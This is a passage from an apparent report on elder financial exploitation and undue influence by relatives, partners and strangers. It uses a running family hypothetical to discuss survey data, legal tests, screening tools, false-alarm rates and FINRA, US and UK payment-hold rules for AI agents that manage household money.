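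AARP assumed that victims report only 12.5% of cases when they know the person responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Older Americans Robbed of $20B a Year by People They Know*. The rate comes from *Relevance of Perpetrator Identity to Reporting Elder Financial and Emotional Mistreatment* (Acierno, 2020), a telephone survey of 774 people who had taken part in a national study eight years earlier. Respondents had not told the authorities about 87.5% of financial abuse by family, friends or acquaintances, compared with 33% of financial abuse by strangers.

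If AARP simply divided by these reporting rates, it multiplied losses to known people by eight and losses to strangers by one and a half. The reported losses would then have been about $2.5 billion to known people and $5.4 billion to strangers. Strangers would have taken about two-thirds of the money before the correction and less than half after it.

Both rates are shaky. If about 5% of the 774 people had suffered financial abuse in the past year, as in the original study, only about 40 of them would have had any abuse to report. The rate for strangers also conflicts with the FTC's evidence. Acierno's survey implies that victims report 67% of financial abuse by strangers, while the FTC, in its high estimate, assumes they report 6.7% of frauds of $1,000 or more. At the FTC's rate, the losses to strangers in AARP's total would rise from $8 billion to about $80 billion, and people the victim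 knows would account for only a fifth of the money.

Acierno's survey covered reports to any authority, while the FTC's study covered only complaints in one database, so neither rate is clearly the right one. The sources also disagree about whether the victim loses more in a typical case to someone they know or to a stranger. Bloomberg gives AARP's average loss as $50,000 when the victim knows the person and $17,000 when they don't, whereas in FinCEN's data the amounts are higher for strangers. It is safe to conclude that relatives and other trusted people take large sums and that most of this is never reported to the authorities, but it is still unclear whether they take more than strangers do.

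### What older people tell interviewers

Surveys can find victims who never complained to anyone. In the National Elder Mistreatment Study, researchers telephoned 5,777 people aged 60 and over across the United States. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Elder Abuse Resource Paper* (2016) reports that 5.2% of them had been financially exploited by family members in the past year. The figure leaves out exploitation by friends, paid aides and strangers, so it can't show what share of all exploitation relatives commit.

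A New York State survey covered more relationships. Lifespan of Greater Rochester's *Under the Radar* (2011) reported on interviews with 4,156 people aged 60 and over, together with a count of the cases that agencies already knew about. Interviewers asked whether anyone had:

- stolen or misused the person's money or property
- used pressure or false pretenses to make them give up rights or property, or sign or change a legal document
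- impersonated them to obtain property or services
- failed to contribute enough to household expenses.

The last question is broader than most people's idea of exploitation. An unemployed son who lives with his mother and doesn't pay for groceries could count, even if she doesn't mind.

*The New York State Cost of Financial Exploitation Study* (2016) found that about 42 in every 1,000 older people had experienced financial exploitation in the past year, about 44 times the rate in agencies' records. Peterson and colleagues analyzed the same survey for a 2014 journal article and found a lower past-year rate of 2.7%, with 4.7% affected at some point since turning 60. At their past-year rate, agencies would have known about roughly one case in 28.

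Peterson's team found that 57.9% of those responsible were family members (most often adult children), 16.9% were friends and neighbors, and 14.9% were paid home aides, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Older Black adults, people living in poverty, and those in large households without a spouse were at greater risk.

In the most recent follow-up, *Estimated Incidence and Factors Associated With Risk of Elder Mistreatment* (2021), Burnes, Hancock and colleagues interviewed 628 of the New York participants again after ten years and left out anyone who had reported abuse the first time. Over the decade, 8.5% experienced financial abuse for the first time. The odds were nearly three times as high for people who had described their health as poor at the start, and about three times as high for Black participants as for white ones.

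Burnes and colleagues found no clear link between living with others and financial abuse, though they had expected people who lived with others to be at greater risk. People who went from living with others to living alone had higher odds of financial abuse, but the estimate was only just statistically significant. Ruth isn't necessarily in more danger because Dana lives with her, and she might not be safer if Dana moved out.

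These surveys probably miss many of the people most at risk. The New York researchers excluded people in institutions and those who failed a short test of memory and thinking. By the second round, many participants had died or moved to nursing homes, and those who remained were healthier and better off than those who had dropped out. People interviewed by phone may also be unwilling to report a relative, especially one who might overhear them.

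### Powers of attorney and joint accounts

None of the four national totals has a separate figure for money taken through a power of attorney or a joint account. FinCEN classifies thefts by payment method, such as a transfer, a check or an online bill payment, and doesn't count how many suspects had legal authority. According to *Elder Abuse Occurs Frequently* (2011), the New York survey counted bank accounts and powers of attorney obtained by force or deception, but combined them with ordinary theft in a single rate. A power of attorney obtained honestly and later misused would be even harder to identify.

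Suppose Dana pressures Ruth into letting her take $20,000 from their joint account. The loss would appear in the FBI's or the FTC's figures only if someone complained, and their categories describe scams by strangers. The bank would see an owner making a permitted withdrawal, and FinCEN would hear about it only if the bank became suspicious anyway. AARP's estimate might allow for unrecorded losses like this one through its correction. A survey interviewer could find out by asking Ruth, if she was able and willing to answer.

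The same is true of Mark. If he used his power of attorney to pay his own debts from Ruth's pension, the bank's records would show an authorized proxy paying bills. If the statements also went to him, Ruth might never find out.

In the FTC's data, someone else filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, a much higher share than for any younger group. The median loss in these reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Relatives can report scams they discover, but they have a strong reason not to report money they are taking themselves.

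Who seems to be responsible also depends on where the case is reported. The National Center on Elder Abuse notes in *Perpetrator Identity and Poly-victimization* that most elder mistreatment cases reported to protective services or the police involve someone the victim knows, on average a generation younger. Those agencies handle neglect and violence as well as financial abuse. Designers would worry about the older person's children if they looked only at those agencies' files, and about strangers if they looked only at the FBI's.

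### Economic abuse between partners

People of any age can also use money to control their partners. Economic abuse includes taking a partner's wages, running up debts in their name, stopping them from working and denying them access to a shared account. Some economic abuse involves no theft, as when a husband makes his wife ask him for grocery money but spends every dollar on the household.

In *Economic abuse between intimate partners in Australia*, Kutin, Russell and Reid (2017) analyzed a national survey of about 17,000 adults and found that 15.7% of women and 7.1% of men had experienced economic abuse by a partner at some point. The British charity Surviving Economic Abuse reported in 2025 that 15% of UK women had experienced it in the past year. The two surveys used different questions, so the similar percentages don't show that the countries have similar rates.

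Economic abuse is almost universal among people who seek help for other abuse. Adams and colleagues developed a scale to measure it in 2008, and 99% of the 103 women they interviewed had experienced it. The women were all using domestic violence services, so the figure doesn't apply to couples in general.

An AI agent that checked for exploitation only when a user was over 60 would miss all of this. An abuser could also use the agent to control a partner's spending. If a couple's agent runs on one partner's login, that partner can see every purchase and block any of them, and the other may be unable to buy a train ticket without asking.

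### Which relationships carry risk

Adult children account for a large share of known thefts from older people, but this could be true even if very few adult children steal. They are often the ones who live nearby, drive a parent to the bank and know the passwords, so they have more opportunity than most people.

Multiplying Peterson's past-year rate of 2.7% by the 57.9% share for family gives a rough estimate that relatives exploit 16 in every 1,000 older people in a year. The national study's figure is 52 in 1,000. On either estimate, about 95% or more of older people reported no such exploitation. The rate could be higher among relatives who handle the money, since they have more opportunity, and higher again when the older person has dementia. The surveys don't measure either group separately, although a designer would most need those rates.

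Access seems to matter more than family relationship. In FinCEN's reports, the suspects were usually the people closest to the victim, emotionally or physically, and many already had the victim's card, checkbook or online banking details. Dana's login gives her that kind of access, and a paid aide who used Ruth's phone would have it too. Mark's power of attorney gives him legal access from a distance. An AI agent should apply the same checks to anyone who can direct Ruth's money, without assuming that a daughter is safe or suspect.

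Shutting relatives out would also have risks. If Leo is a fraudster, Dana is the person most likely to notice, and an AI agent that hid Ruth's payments from Dana to prevent theft would make his fraud easier. Ruth should be able to choose what each person can see.

When Dana's AI agent makes a transfer online, no teller meets Ruth, so bank employees also lose a chance to notice that something is wrong. FinCEN found that both scammers and relatives who steal prefer payments that avoid bank employees, who can see that a customer is nervous or that someone else is answering for her.

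## Detecting coercion and undue influence

An AI agent has access only to messages and transactions, and pressure within a family may leave no trace in either. Undue influence is also hard to prove in court, partly because it happens without witnesses (California Courts, 2024). Legal tests therefore rely heavily on facts that an outsider can check, some of which software can detect.

### California's four factors

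California law defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity, and it requires courts to consider four factors (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, 2025). The table applies them to the hypothetical case in which Ruth asks to give Dana $20,000 after Dana has spent weeks saying that she will move out and stop visiting unless Ruth gives her the money.

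| Factor | Evidence a court can consider | Ruth's $20,000 gift |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Illness, disability, distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew | Ruth is 79 and struggles with the stairs, and Dana knows how much she relies on her |
| Apparent authority | Being a relative, caregiver, fiduciary or professional adviser | Dana is her daughter and runs the AI agent |
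| Tactics | Controlling medication, sleep, visitors or information; affection or intimidation; haste or secrecy | Dana threatens to leave |
| Fairness of the result | The loss, any break with earlier plans, and what the person received in return | The gift is 37% of what Ruth paid in, but Dana may have earned it |

An unfair result isn't enough by itself to prove undue influence. A judge also doesn't have to find all four factors, according to *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019). The last factor could help Dana. If she has looked after her mother for three years without pay, $20,000 comes to about $128 a week, and Ruth may feel she is settling a debt.

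Tactics are harder to judge, because families put pressure on each other all the time. Dana is free to move out, and to tell her mother that she can't afford to keep caring for her without pay. Ruth would then face a hard choice, but she could still make it herself. I would be much more worried if Dana raised the subject only late at night, told Ruth that she would die alone, and insisted that Mark mustn't find out. The statute lists intimidation, secrecy and inappropriate timing as evidence.

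### When a transaction needs explaining

The leading English decision, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), covered eight cases in which a wife put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. The wives later argued they had signed under their husbands' undue influence.

Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, explained that a person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But the other party usually has to explain the transaction if the person making the allegation trusted them to manage her finances and the transaction "calls for explanation". A gift calls for explanation if, unlike a birthday present, it is too large to be accounted for by ordinary motives such as friendship, family ties or charity. The greater the loss, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

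English law presumes that one person had influence over the other in a few relationships, including parent and child. The parent-child presumption is meant for children's gifts to their parents, so it probably wouldn't help Ruth. She would have to show that she relied on Dana, which would be easy if Dana's AI agent had been paying Ruth's bills for a year.

An AI agent could check both of Lord Nicholls's facts. It can see that Dana handles Ruth's money and whether Ruth has ever given her anything like $20,000 before. Together, these facts are a good reason to ask about the payment before making it, though neither is evidence that Dana has done something wrong.

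English law is broader than California's in that the victim doesn't have to end up worse off. The House of Lords observed, though, that people rarely complain about a transaction that did them no harm.

#### Why the Lords didn't ask banks to detect pressure

The House of Lords considered it neither desirable nor practicable for banks to find out whether a husband was pressuring his wife. It reasoned that many wives would be outraged by the questions, and that even the solicitor advising the wife would usually lack the evidence to answer them. The inquiry would also be expensive in every case for the sake of a small minority.

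The judges chose a simpler rule. A bank is "put on inquiry" whenever someone guarantees another person's debt and the relationship between them isn't commercial. Despite the name, it doesn't have to investigate. It has to take reasonable steps to make sure that the person understands the risk, which usually means getting written confirmation from a solicitor. The solicitor has to see the wife face to face, without her husband, and cover at least four matters:

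1. What the documents are, and what could happen if she signs. She might lose her home or go bankrupt.
2. How serious the risk is, including the amount she could owe and whether the couple could repay it from anything else.
3. That she has a choice, and that the decision is hers alone.
4. Whether she wants to go ahead, or would prefer the solicitor to negotiate better terms.

The bank also has to contact the wife directly and wait for her own reply. The solicitor's job is to advise her, and she may still make an unwise decision for her own reasons. A solicitor should refuse to continue only in exceptional cases, when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

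These steps can't rule out undue influence, as the judges acknowledged, because a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under pressure. The rule also covers guarantees, not everyday payments, so it wouldn't oblige a bank to speak to Ruth before it sent Dana $20,000. But it has an advantage that designers of AI agents could copy. Every wife who guarantees her husband's debts gets the same private meeting, so neither she nor the bank has to accuse him of pressuring her before it takes place.

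### Coercive control

Lawsuits over undue influence usually concern a single transaction, such as a will or a contract. Coercive control is a pattern of behavior through which one person dominates another, for example by isolating, monitoring and threatening them and rationing their money. A husband might check his wife's receipts, keep all the passwords and give her a weekly allowance. Some happy couples agree to each of these arrangements, and a bank would see nothing odd in the payments. The harm comes from the combination and from what happens to her if she objects.

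In England and Wales, repeated or continuous controlling or coercive behavior toward a partner or relative has been a crime since 2015 if it has a serious effect on the victim. The law can apply to a mother and her adult daughter as well as to spouses.

Technology gives an abuser more ways to exercise this control. *Paying the Price* (Bellini, 2023) analyzed the records of 158 survivors of partner abuse who had gone to a New York clinic for help with technology, and drew on interviews with 16 professionals who assist people facing financial abuse. Some abusers broke into accounts, often through a password manager or a password reset. Others already had access because they owned the account or the survivor had added them to it. One woman said everything was in her partner's name and she was "invisible to the banks". Another survivor could use her ex-husband's credit account, but he kept threatening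 to remove her if she upset him.

Bellini identified four motives among abusers: to exploit, monitor, restrict or sabotage a survivor's money. An abuser may gain nothing from the last two. Some abusers canceled grocery orders, changed delivery times or upgraded subscriptions to more expensive versions. These are ordinary chores for an AI agent, which would carry them out for whoever held the login. A fraud detector that looked for money flowing to the abuser would miss them, because a canceled grocery order, for example, produces no payment.

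Most of the survivors were women who had left the relationship and were already getting help, so the study can't show how common each tactic is. It does show why complaints often fail. When one survivor reported furniture her abuser had bought through her shopping account, the company replied that the purchase looked fine.

### Screening tools for professionals

The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016) is a form for Adult Protective Services, the agencies that investigate abuse of older and disabled adults. It has a checklist for each of the four legal factors. An investigator ticks whatever applies, adds examples and marks which factors seem to be present. The form has no score or threshold. Possible next steps include a capacity assessment, interviews with friends and neighbors, and a call to the police.

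Many items on the form would apply to an honest caregiver. Dana is a relative with access to her mother's home and finances, and the list of tactics includes moving into the older person's home. Mark is a relative with a power of attorney, which is also on the form. These items identify who has the opportunity to exert influence, which includes almost anyone who helps. The more informative items describe behavior, such as keeping visitors away, replacing the person's usual doctor or lawyer, and rushing them into secret decisions.

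Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed the form through focus groups with 33 people who worked in adult protection, a pilot with 15 staff, and interviews with four experts and two administrators. They left its reliability and validity to future research, so their study didn't show whether two investigators would fill it in the same way or how often it would identify real cases.

Peter Lichtenberg of Wayne State University and his colleagues have developed scales that do produce scores. The longest, the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale, covers a particular financial decision and the person's awareness of their finances, psychological vulnerability and exposure to undue influence. *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* describes it as apparently the most comprehensive of the measures reviewed, although only 1.8% of the reviewed studies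 had used it. An examiner asked the questions in every study that used the scale.

The evidence for these scales varies:

| Scale | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long rating scale | 95 older adults | Scores were related to planning and reasoning ability, and to being female |
| Short screening scale | 118 people, 45 of them with cognitive impairment | People with impairment were more likely to score as high-risk |
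| Exploitation vulnerability scale, 17 questions | 242 people, 78 of them with confirmed exploitation | Victims tended to score higher than non-victims |

The first result comes from Flores and Lichtenberg (2022), *Cross-Validation of the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale*, and the second from Campbell and Lichtenberg (2019), *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults*. Both suggest that the scales detect problems with thinking. That is useful, but the scales may miss coercion of someone who thinks clearly, such as a woman with an excellent memory who gives in to her daughter's threats.

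*Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* reports the third result, which is the most relevant. If a researcher picked one victim and one non-victim at random, the victim would have the higher score about 82% of the time. But the victims answered after they had been exploited. If losing money had made them more anxious about their finances, the scale might be worse at identifying people before they lost any.

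Human experts don't offer a reliable standard for software to imitate either. *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who testify about undue influence have lacked a clear definition and been given contradictory professional advice, though it describes California's statute as an improvement. In a British study, *Factors influencing decision-making by social care and health sector professionals*, staff who judged descriptions of possible financial abuse were more certain of abuse the lower the older person's mental capacity was. If professionals generally think this way, they may be slower to recognize the exploitation of someone who is mentally sharp.

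### Warning signs an AI agent could see

Many of the behaviors on these checklists take place out of an AI agent's sight, but some would show up in messages or payments. All of them have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| A payment to someone new | A new roofer, a gift or an old debt | The bank details came in the same message that demanded the money |
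| A request for secrecy | A birthday surprise, or a normal wish for privacy | The person asking for secrecy is the one who will get the money |
| Urgency | A burst pipe | A new deadline appears whenever someone asks a question |
| A change of writing style | Dictation, a writing assistant or a new phone | It happens only in messages about money |
| One person always speaking for another | Poor eyesight, arthritis or a dislike of computers | The other person never gets to answer, even by phone |
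| A pension going to a different account | A change of bank | The new account belongs to somebody else |
| Repeatedly canceled purchases | A tight budget the couple agreed on | Only one partner's purchases are affected, including food and train tickets |

Some signs are more serious than others. *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation* measured exploitation with a questionnaire that gives extra weight to major thefts, such as redirecting someone's direct deposit. A diverted pension is also easier to check than a change of tone, because the bank can find out who owns the account receiving the money.

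Some signs of coercion or undue influence are useless in some households. One person always speaking for another can be such a sign, but Dana always speaks for Ruth because they use Dana's login and the software gives Ruth no other way to speak. An AI agent that treated this as suspicious would suspect every family that shares a login.

Even researchers with far more information than an AI agent rely on several people's judgment. *The WALLET Study* combined bank statements with interviews and required a personal finance expert, a social worker and a clinical psychologist to agree on whether exploitation had occurred. They still couldn't reliably establish how much money each victim had lost.

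### Testing AI models on real complaints

*Shortchanged* (Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used language models to search complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for financial abuse by partners. The study started with about 2.76 million complaints, of which 974,000 included the customer's own description of what had happened.

Researchers first searched complaints for words about partners within ten words of a term suggesting financial abuse. Human readers judged only 288 of the 1,179 matches relevant. A model then converted complaints into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a second program sorted them into groups. The researchers read samples from the groups that contained the most known cases, added any new ones and repeated the process. After six rounds they had 513 relevant complaints, or 464 after removing duplicates and resubmissions.

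The model was clearly useful, since 221 of the 513 complaints didn't match the original word search. But it only helped find complaints for the researchers to read. Five researchers each read 2,400 complaints, and each complaint was checked by two of them. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe their collection as a sample, so the collection can't show how many cases they missed.

Only one of the 464 complainants called the experience "financial abuse". The others described unknown accounts, unpaid child support or a damaged credit score, so an AI agent that waited for a user to say "abuse" would miss most cases like these. The software also had more trouble with shared finances. It was less likely to put complaints containing words such as "our" and "we" in the group with the most known cases, perhaps because a victim is harder to identify when both partners lose money. An agent may have the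 same trouble with joint accounts like Ruth and Dana's.

Current models are much more capable than these and would probably understand the complaints better, but that wouldn't fully solve the problem. The complainants were telling their own stories, often after a divorce, and had no abuser beside them as they typed. An AI agent would have to recognize the abuse while it was happening, possibly from messages the abuser wrote.

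### Why most alerts could be wrong

Like the speech tests for cognitive decline, a detector of exploitation would produce many false alarms. The share of its alerts that are correct is

p × s ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of people or payments that are truly affected, s is the share of those that the detector catches (its sensitivity), and f is the share of unaffected ones that it wrongly flags.

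The next table gives two worked examples. All the rates are illustrative and don't describe any real product. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* gives a range of 5% to 17% a year for people aged 60 and over, and the 5% in the first column is the low end of that range.

| | Checking people | Checking payments |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,000 people | 100,000 payments |
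| Truly affected | 50 (5%) | 100 (1 in 1,000) |
| Correct alerts, at 80% sensitivity | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | 95 (10% of the other 950) | 999 (1% of the other 99,900) |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 40 of 135, or about 30% | 80 of 1,079, or about 7% |

The payment detector has a much lower false-alarm rate, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct because bad payments are so rare. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.08% of good payments.

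An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth having if the response is mild. A household that made 60 payments a month would get about seven false alarms a year from this detector. Answering a brief question each time is worth it for a good chance of stopping a theft, but it would be intolerable if every false alarm froze an account or led to a call to the police about Dana.

A second detector could help a great deal if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. If the AI agent acted only when both raised an alert, it would flag 64 bad payments and about 10 good ones, so more than 85% of its alerts would be correct. It would also miss 36 bad payments instead of 20. But warning signs often occur together for innocent reasons. A surprise anniversary trip can involve a new payee, a request for secrecy and a deadline, so three signs may be little better than one.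 Asking Ruth provides a different kind of evidence, if she can answer freely.

Real screening tests can perform worse than the 80% in the table. *Measuring Utility of VASS Elder Mistreatment Screener* (Tuseth, Dong and Bergren, 2021) compared a ten-question test with a much longer questionnaire in 3,157 older Chinese Americans. The longer one, which covered physical, psychological and sexual mistreatment, neglect and financial exploitation, identified 637 people who reported some form of mistreatment. The short test missed 365 of them, or 57%. An AI agent therefore shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well.

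### Asking the owner in private

The best way to find out whether Ruth wants to give Dana $20,000 is to ask her when Dana isn't there. Someone adapting the House of Lords' list to a gift would explain to Ruth that the money will leave the joint account and that she may not get it back, then go through what she would have left and what her care might cost. They would tell her that the decision is hers and she doesn't have to make it today, and ask what she wants to do. She might prefer a smaller gift, or regular pay for Dana's help.

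That person should be independent of Dana. The Lords did let a wife's solicitor also act for her husband, mainly to save money, but only because the solicitor owes professional duties to the wife alone when advising her. An AI agent on Dana's login owes Ruth no such duty, and the conversation would stay in a chat history that Dana can read. Ruth's bank is a better choice because she is its customer and it can contact her without going through Dana.

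A private question works only if it reaches the right person. Bellini, Lee and colleagues, in *The Digital-Safety Risks of Financial Technologies for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, tested 30 banking and payment apps from the point of view of an abuser who has or can get the victim's phone, and who knows the passwords or can force the victim to reveal them. Such a person can use the app's normal buttons and needs no technical skill. Several apps didn't tell users when someone changed the fingerprint or face settings, and some could be reopened without a new check. The companies may have fixed these faults since, but an abuser holding the victim's phone can still read text messages sent to it.

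Bellini and colleagues expect some of their findings to apply to other close relationships, including those between adult children and elderly parents. If Dana has Ruth's phone and knows the passcode, a correct reply to a code sent to that phone doesn't show that Ruth entered it. A fingerprint is better evidence, unless Dana has added her own. A video call could show Ruth's face while Dana sat just out of view.

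Asking about coercion can also put the victim in danger. If an abuser monitors the victim's phone and sees the message "Is someone pressuring you to make this payment?", the victim may have to explain it. "Please call us about your transfer" reveals less. Routine calls are safer still. If the bank calls every older customer about every large transfer to a relative, a call doesn't imply that anyone has complained.

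Some channels, such as a visit to a branch or a call to a number that Ruth gave the bank years ago, are harder for another person to control. Neither is certain to work. Dana may drive Ruth to the branch, and Ruth may say yes because she has to go home with Dana afterwards. Private confirmation gives Ruth a chance to say no, but a yes is weaker evidence of what she wants than a no, particularly if she depends on Dana for her meals.

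### A message from Ruth's phone

Suppose Ruth has told the AI agent to leave the joint account alone, so it hasn't sent Dana the $20,000. At 9:40 that evening, the agent receives an email from Ruth's phone: "I have reconsidered. Kindly proceed with the transfer to Dana. There is no need to telephone me." Ruth's other emails are short and chatty, and she signs them "Mom".

The email shows that someone had access to Ruth's phone or email account. The formal style suggests that it wasn't Ruth, but she may have used a writing assistant or taken more care because the sum was large. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 messages like this come from someone other than the phone's owner, and that the style is unusual in 60% of those and 20% of the genuine ones. Then 12 false messages and 16 genuine ones would have an unusual style, so a message with an unusual style would have a 43% chance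 of being false. That is high enough to justify a call but far too low to justify accusing Dana.

Identifying the writer wouldn't settle the matter anyway:

| Who typed it | Ruth decided freely | Ruth gave in to threats | Ruth knew nothing about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A valid gift, if she has capacity | Possible undue influence | Not possible |
| Dana | Also a valid gift, because Ruth can dictate a message | Possible undue influence | Not Ruth's instruction at all |

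Perfect software for recognizing writing styles could tell the AI agent which row applies, but the agent needs to know the column, and only a conversation with Ruth is likely to reveal that. The line about not telephoning makes calling her more important, because an impostor has the strongest reason to discourage a call.

The agent should leave the money where it is and keep paying the bills. It shouldn't reply to the email to ask whether Ruth sent it, since whoever wrote it could answer. It also can't investigate without Dana knowing, because she can see everything it does on her login. It can truthfully tell her that it won't send a payment this large based on an email when the last clear instruction was to leave the account alone, and that her mother can arrange the transfer with the bank.

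A bank employee could see Ruth alone and first ask what the payment is for. If she is puzzled because she never sent an email, her answer is far more useful than any analysis of her writing style. If she understands the gift, knows she can refuse and still wants to make it, Dana should get the money, even if Dana typed the email.

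## What to do when exploitation is suspected

The AI agent left the $20,000 in the joint account and suggested that Ruth speak to her bank. It could instead have alerted Mark, reported Dana to the authorities, or asked a question and then made the payment. Most warning signs have innocent explanations, so the harm a response would do to an innocent family matters as much as the strength of the suspicion.

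| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the payment is for | One unusual feature, such as a new payee | Slight annoyance, unless an abuser reads the question |
| Explain the risk | The payment resembles a known scam or would be hard to recover | The owner feels patronized and may ignore the next warning |
| Delay the payment | Specific facts that suggest deception or pressure | A late fee, a lost purchase or embarrassment |
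| Notify someone the owner trusts | The same facts, and the owner can't be reached or her answers don't resolve them | A relative learns something private |
| Refuse | The person has no authority, or the owner has clearly said no | Someone can't use their own money |
| Report to protective services or the police | Reasonable grounds to believe that someone is exploiting the owner | Officials investigate an innocent relative |

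The agent needs stronger evidence to notify Mark than to delay a payment briefly, unless Ruth has given permission in advance. A delayed payment can still go out the next day, but once Mark learns that his mother has been sending money to a man she met two months ago, the agent can't undo the disclosure.

Before sending Leo the $8,000, the agent might ask Ruth whether she has met him in person, explain that a bank transfer is hard to recover, and offer to pay the dentist directly. Paying the dentist would still cover the work if Leo really needs it. *Regulatory Notice 26-02* from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, cites research that gives some support to explaining and delaying. In a survey of 1,375 people who had reported scams, those who already knew about a type of fraud were less likely to fall for it, and this held for nearly every type. In an experiment, people feeling strong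 emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant, were more willing to buy falsely advertised goods. Neither study tested a delay or dealt with pressure from a relative.

An AI agent should refuse to make the $25,000 gift Mark wants when his power of attorney doesn't allow it, but it shouldn't refuse Ruth just because her children think a choice she freely made is foolish. A person rather than the agent should decide whether to report anyone, because a report could lead Dana to move out even if she has done nothing wrong. That person doesn't have to prove exploitation before reporting it, because Adult Protective Services can interview Ruth and the people around her, which the agent can't do.

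### Holds on investment accounts

A hold is a temporary delay of a payment while someone checks a suspicion. FINRA's Rule 2165 lets brokerage firms place holds for customers aged 65 and over, and for younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. The firm must reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer or tried to, is exploiting them now, or will try to exploit them. The rule's definition of exploitation includes gaining control of a person's money through undue influence or a power of attorney, so it covers relatives as well as strangers.

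Suppose Ruth also had a brokerage account and asked the firm to send $20,000 from it to Dana. Under guidance that FINRA updated in November 2026, a firm that suspected Dana could proceed like this:

1. On Monday, a supervisor or a member of the compliance or legal staff places the hold.
2. By Wednesday, the firm tells everyone authorized to use the account, and any trusted contact, about the hold and the reason for it. It can leave Dana out while it investigates her.
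3. The hold lasts up to 15 business days, or three weeks. The firm can add 10 business days if its own review supports the suspicion.
4. If the firm has reported the matter to a state agency or a court, it can add another 30, for a total of 55 business days, or 11 weeks.
5. A state agency can ask the firm to wait even longer, without a formal order. An agency or a court can also end the hold early.

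Ruth's regular bills must still go through. If a firm blocks her electricity payment with no reason to suspect that payment, the rule doesn't protect the firm. Even when the rule does protect a firm, it shields it only from some of FINRA's other rules, and Ruth could still sue. The rule never requires a firm to place a hold.

FINRA (2026) announced in August that it had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let firms place longer holds, of up to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. It also proposed a new delay of up to 10 business days for customers of any age when a firm reasonably believes that someone is defrauding them. In its January draft, FINRA had suggested five days for this delay because of concerns about customers' autonomy and lost investment opportunities. The SEC had not decided on the proposals as of October 12, according to FINRA's regulatory agenda.

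The January draft defined fraud as a deceptive scheme that results in a request based on false or misleading information, so it wouldn't cover pressure without deception. For example, Dana might truthfully tell her mother that she will move out unless she gets the money. The firm would then have to use the existing rule, which covers undue influence, but only for older or impaired customers.

Others have asked for changes. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, supports stronger protection but wants clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief. The American Securities Association, an industry group, supports short delays but warns that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

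Mutual funds may soon have a similar power. The House passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act 414 to 2 in June, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on November 18, 2026. The bill was awaiting President Trump's signature on November 19, according to *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026). Funds that opted in could delay paying out an investor's money for 15 business days, and for another 10 if they confirmed the exploitation. A court or state regulator could allow a longer delay. The age and impairment conditions are almost the same as FINRA's.

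### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is a person named in advance whom an institution may notify if it has a concern. This person has no power over the account. FINRA Rule 4512 requires brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get a trusted contact's name from each customer, but asking on a form is enough, and the customer can decline.

The firm can contact a customer's trusted contact person about possible exploitation, the customer's health or current contact details, or the identity of a guardian or the holder of a power of attorney. It has to explain this in writing when it asks the customer to name someone. It can call the trusted contact before it places a hold. If Ruth seemed confused on the phone, for example, the firm could ask her trusted contact whether she was ill, but that person couldn't approve or cancel her payment.

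In a 2024 survey cited by FINRA, 42% of investors said they had authorized a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Of those without one, 81% didn't remember anyone asking them to name one, and 49% were willing to. FINRA has proposed letting firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and letting customers name one person for all their accounts at a firm, though asking customers more clearly might achieve as much.

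### Banks and reporting

FINRA's rule doesn't cover Ruth's joint bank account. Whether her bank can delay a payment depends on state law and the account agreement. Under a 2017 Texas law, a bank that reports suspected exploitation of an older or disabled customer can hold related payments for 10 business days, and for up to 30 more if an investigating agency asks. Pennsylvania's Senate has approved a bill that would let bank employees freeze transactions if they believe a fraudster is targeting an older person. It would also require banks to notify protective services and the police in some cases, including when the victim has diminished cognitive capacity, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Senate OKs bill allowing banks to freeze senior fraud* (2026).

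States also differ on whether banks must report exploitation. California requires bank employees to report suspected financial abuse of older adults. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 doesn't require anyone to report, but it protects financial institutions and certain trained staff from liability for telling the authorities about suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over. The staff must act in good faith and with reasonable care. The protection for individuals covers supervisors, compliance and legal staff, and some licensed advisers, so a bank teller would normally pass a concern to a manager. The act covers only the report, so a bank that also delays the payment needs another legal basis for doing so.

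Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to delay a payment within the UK if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty and need time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. Payments normally have to arrive by the end of the next business day, but in these cases the bank can take until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason, unless that would be unlawful, and must cover any interest or charges the delay causes them.

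The power applies to customers of any age, but only when the bank suspects someone other than the payer. If Leo has tricked Ruth, her bank can delay her payment to him. If Dana orders a transfer to herself from the joint account, she is probably the payer, so the bank would have to rely on its account terms instead.

| Who can delay | Whose payments | Longest delay | Status |
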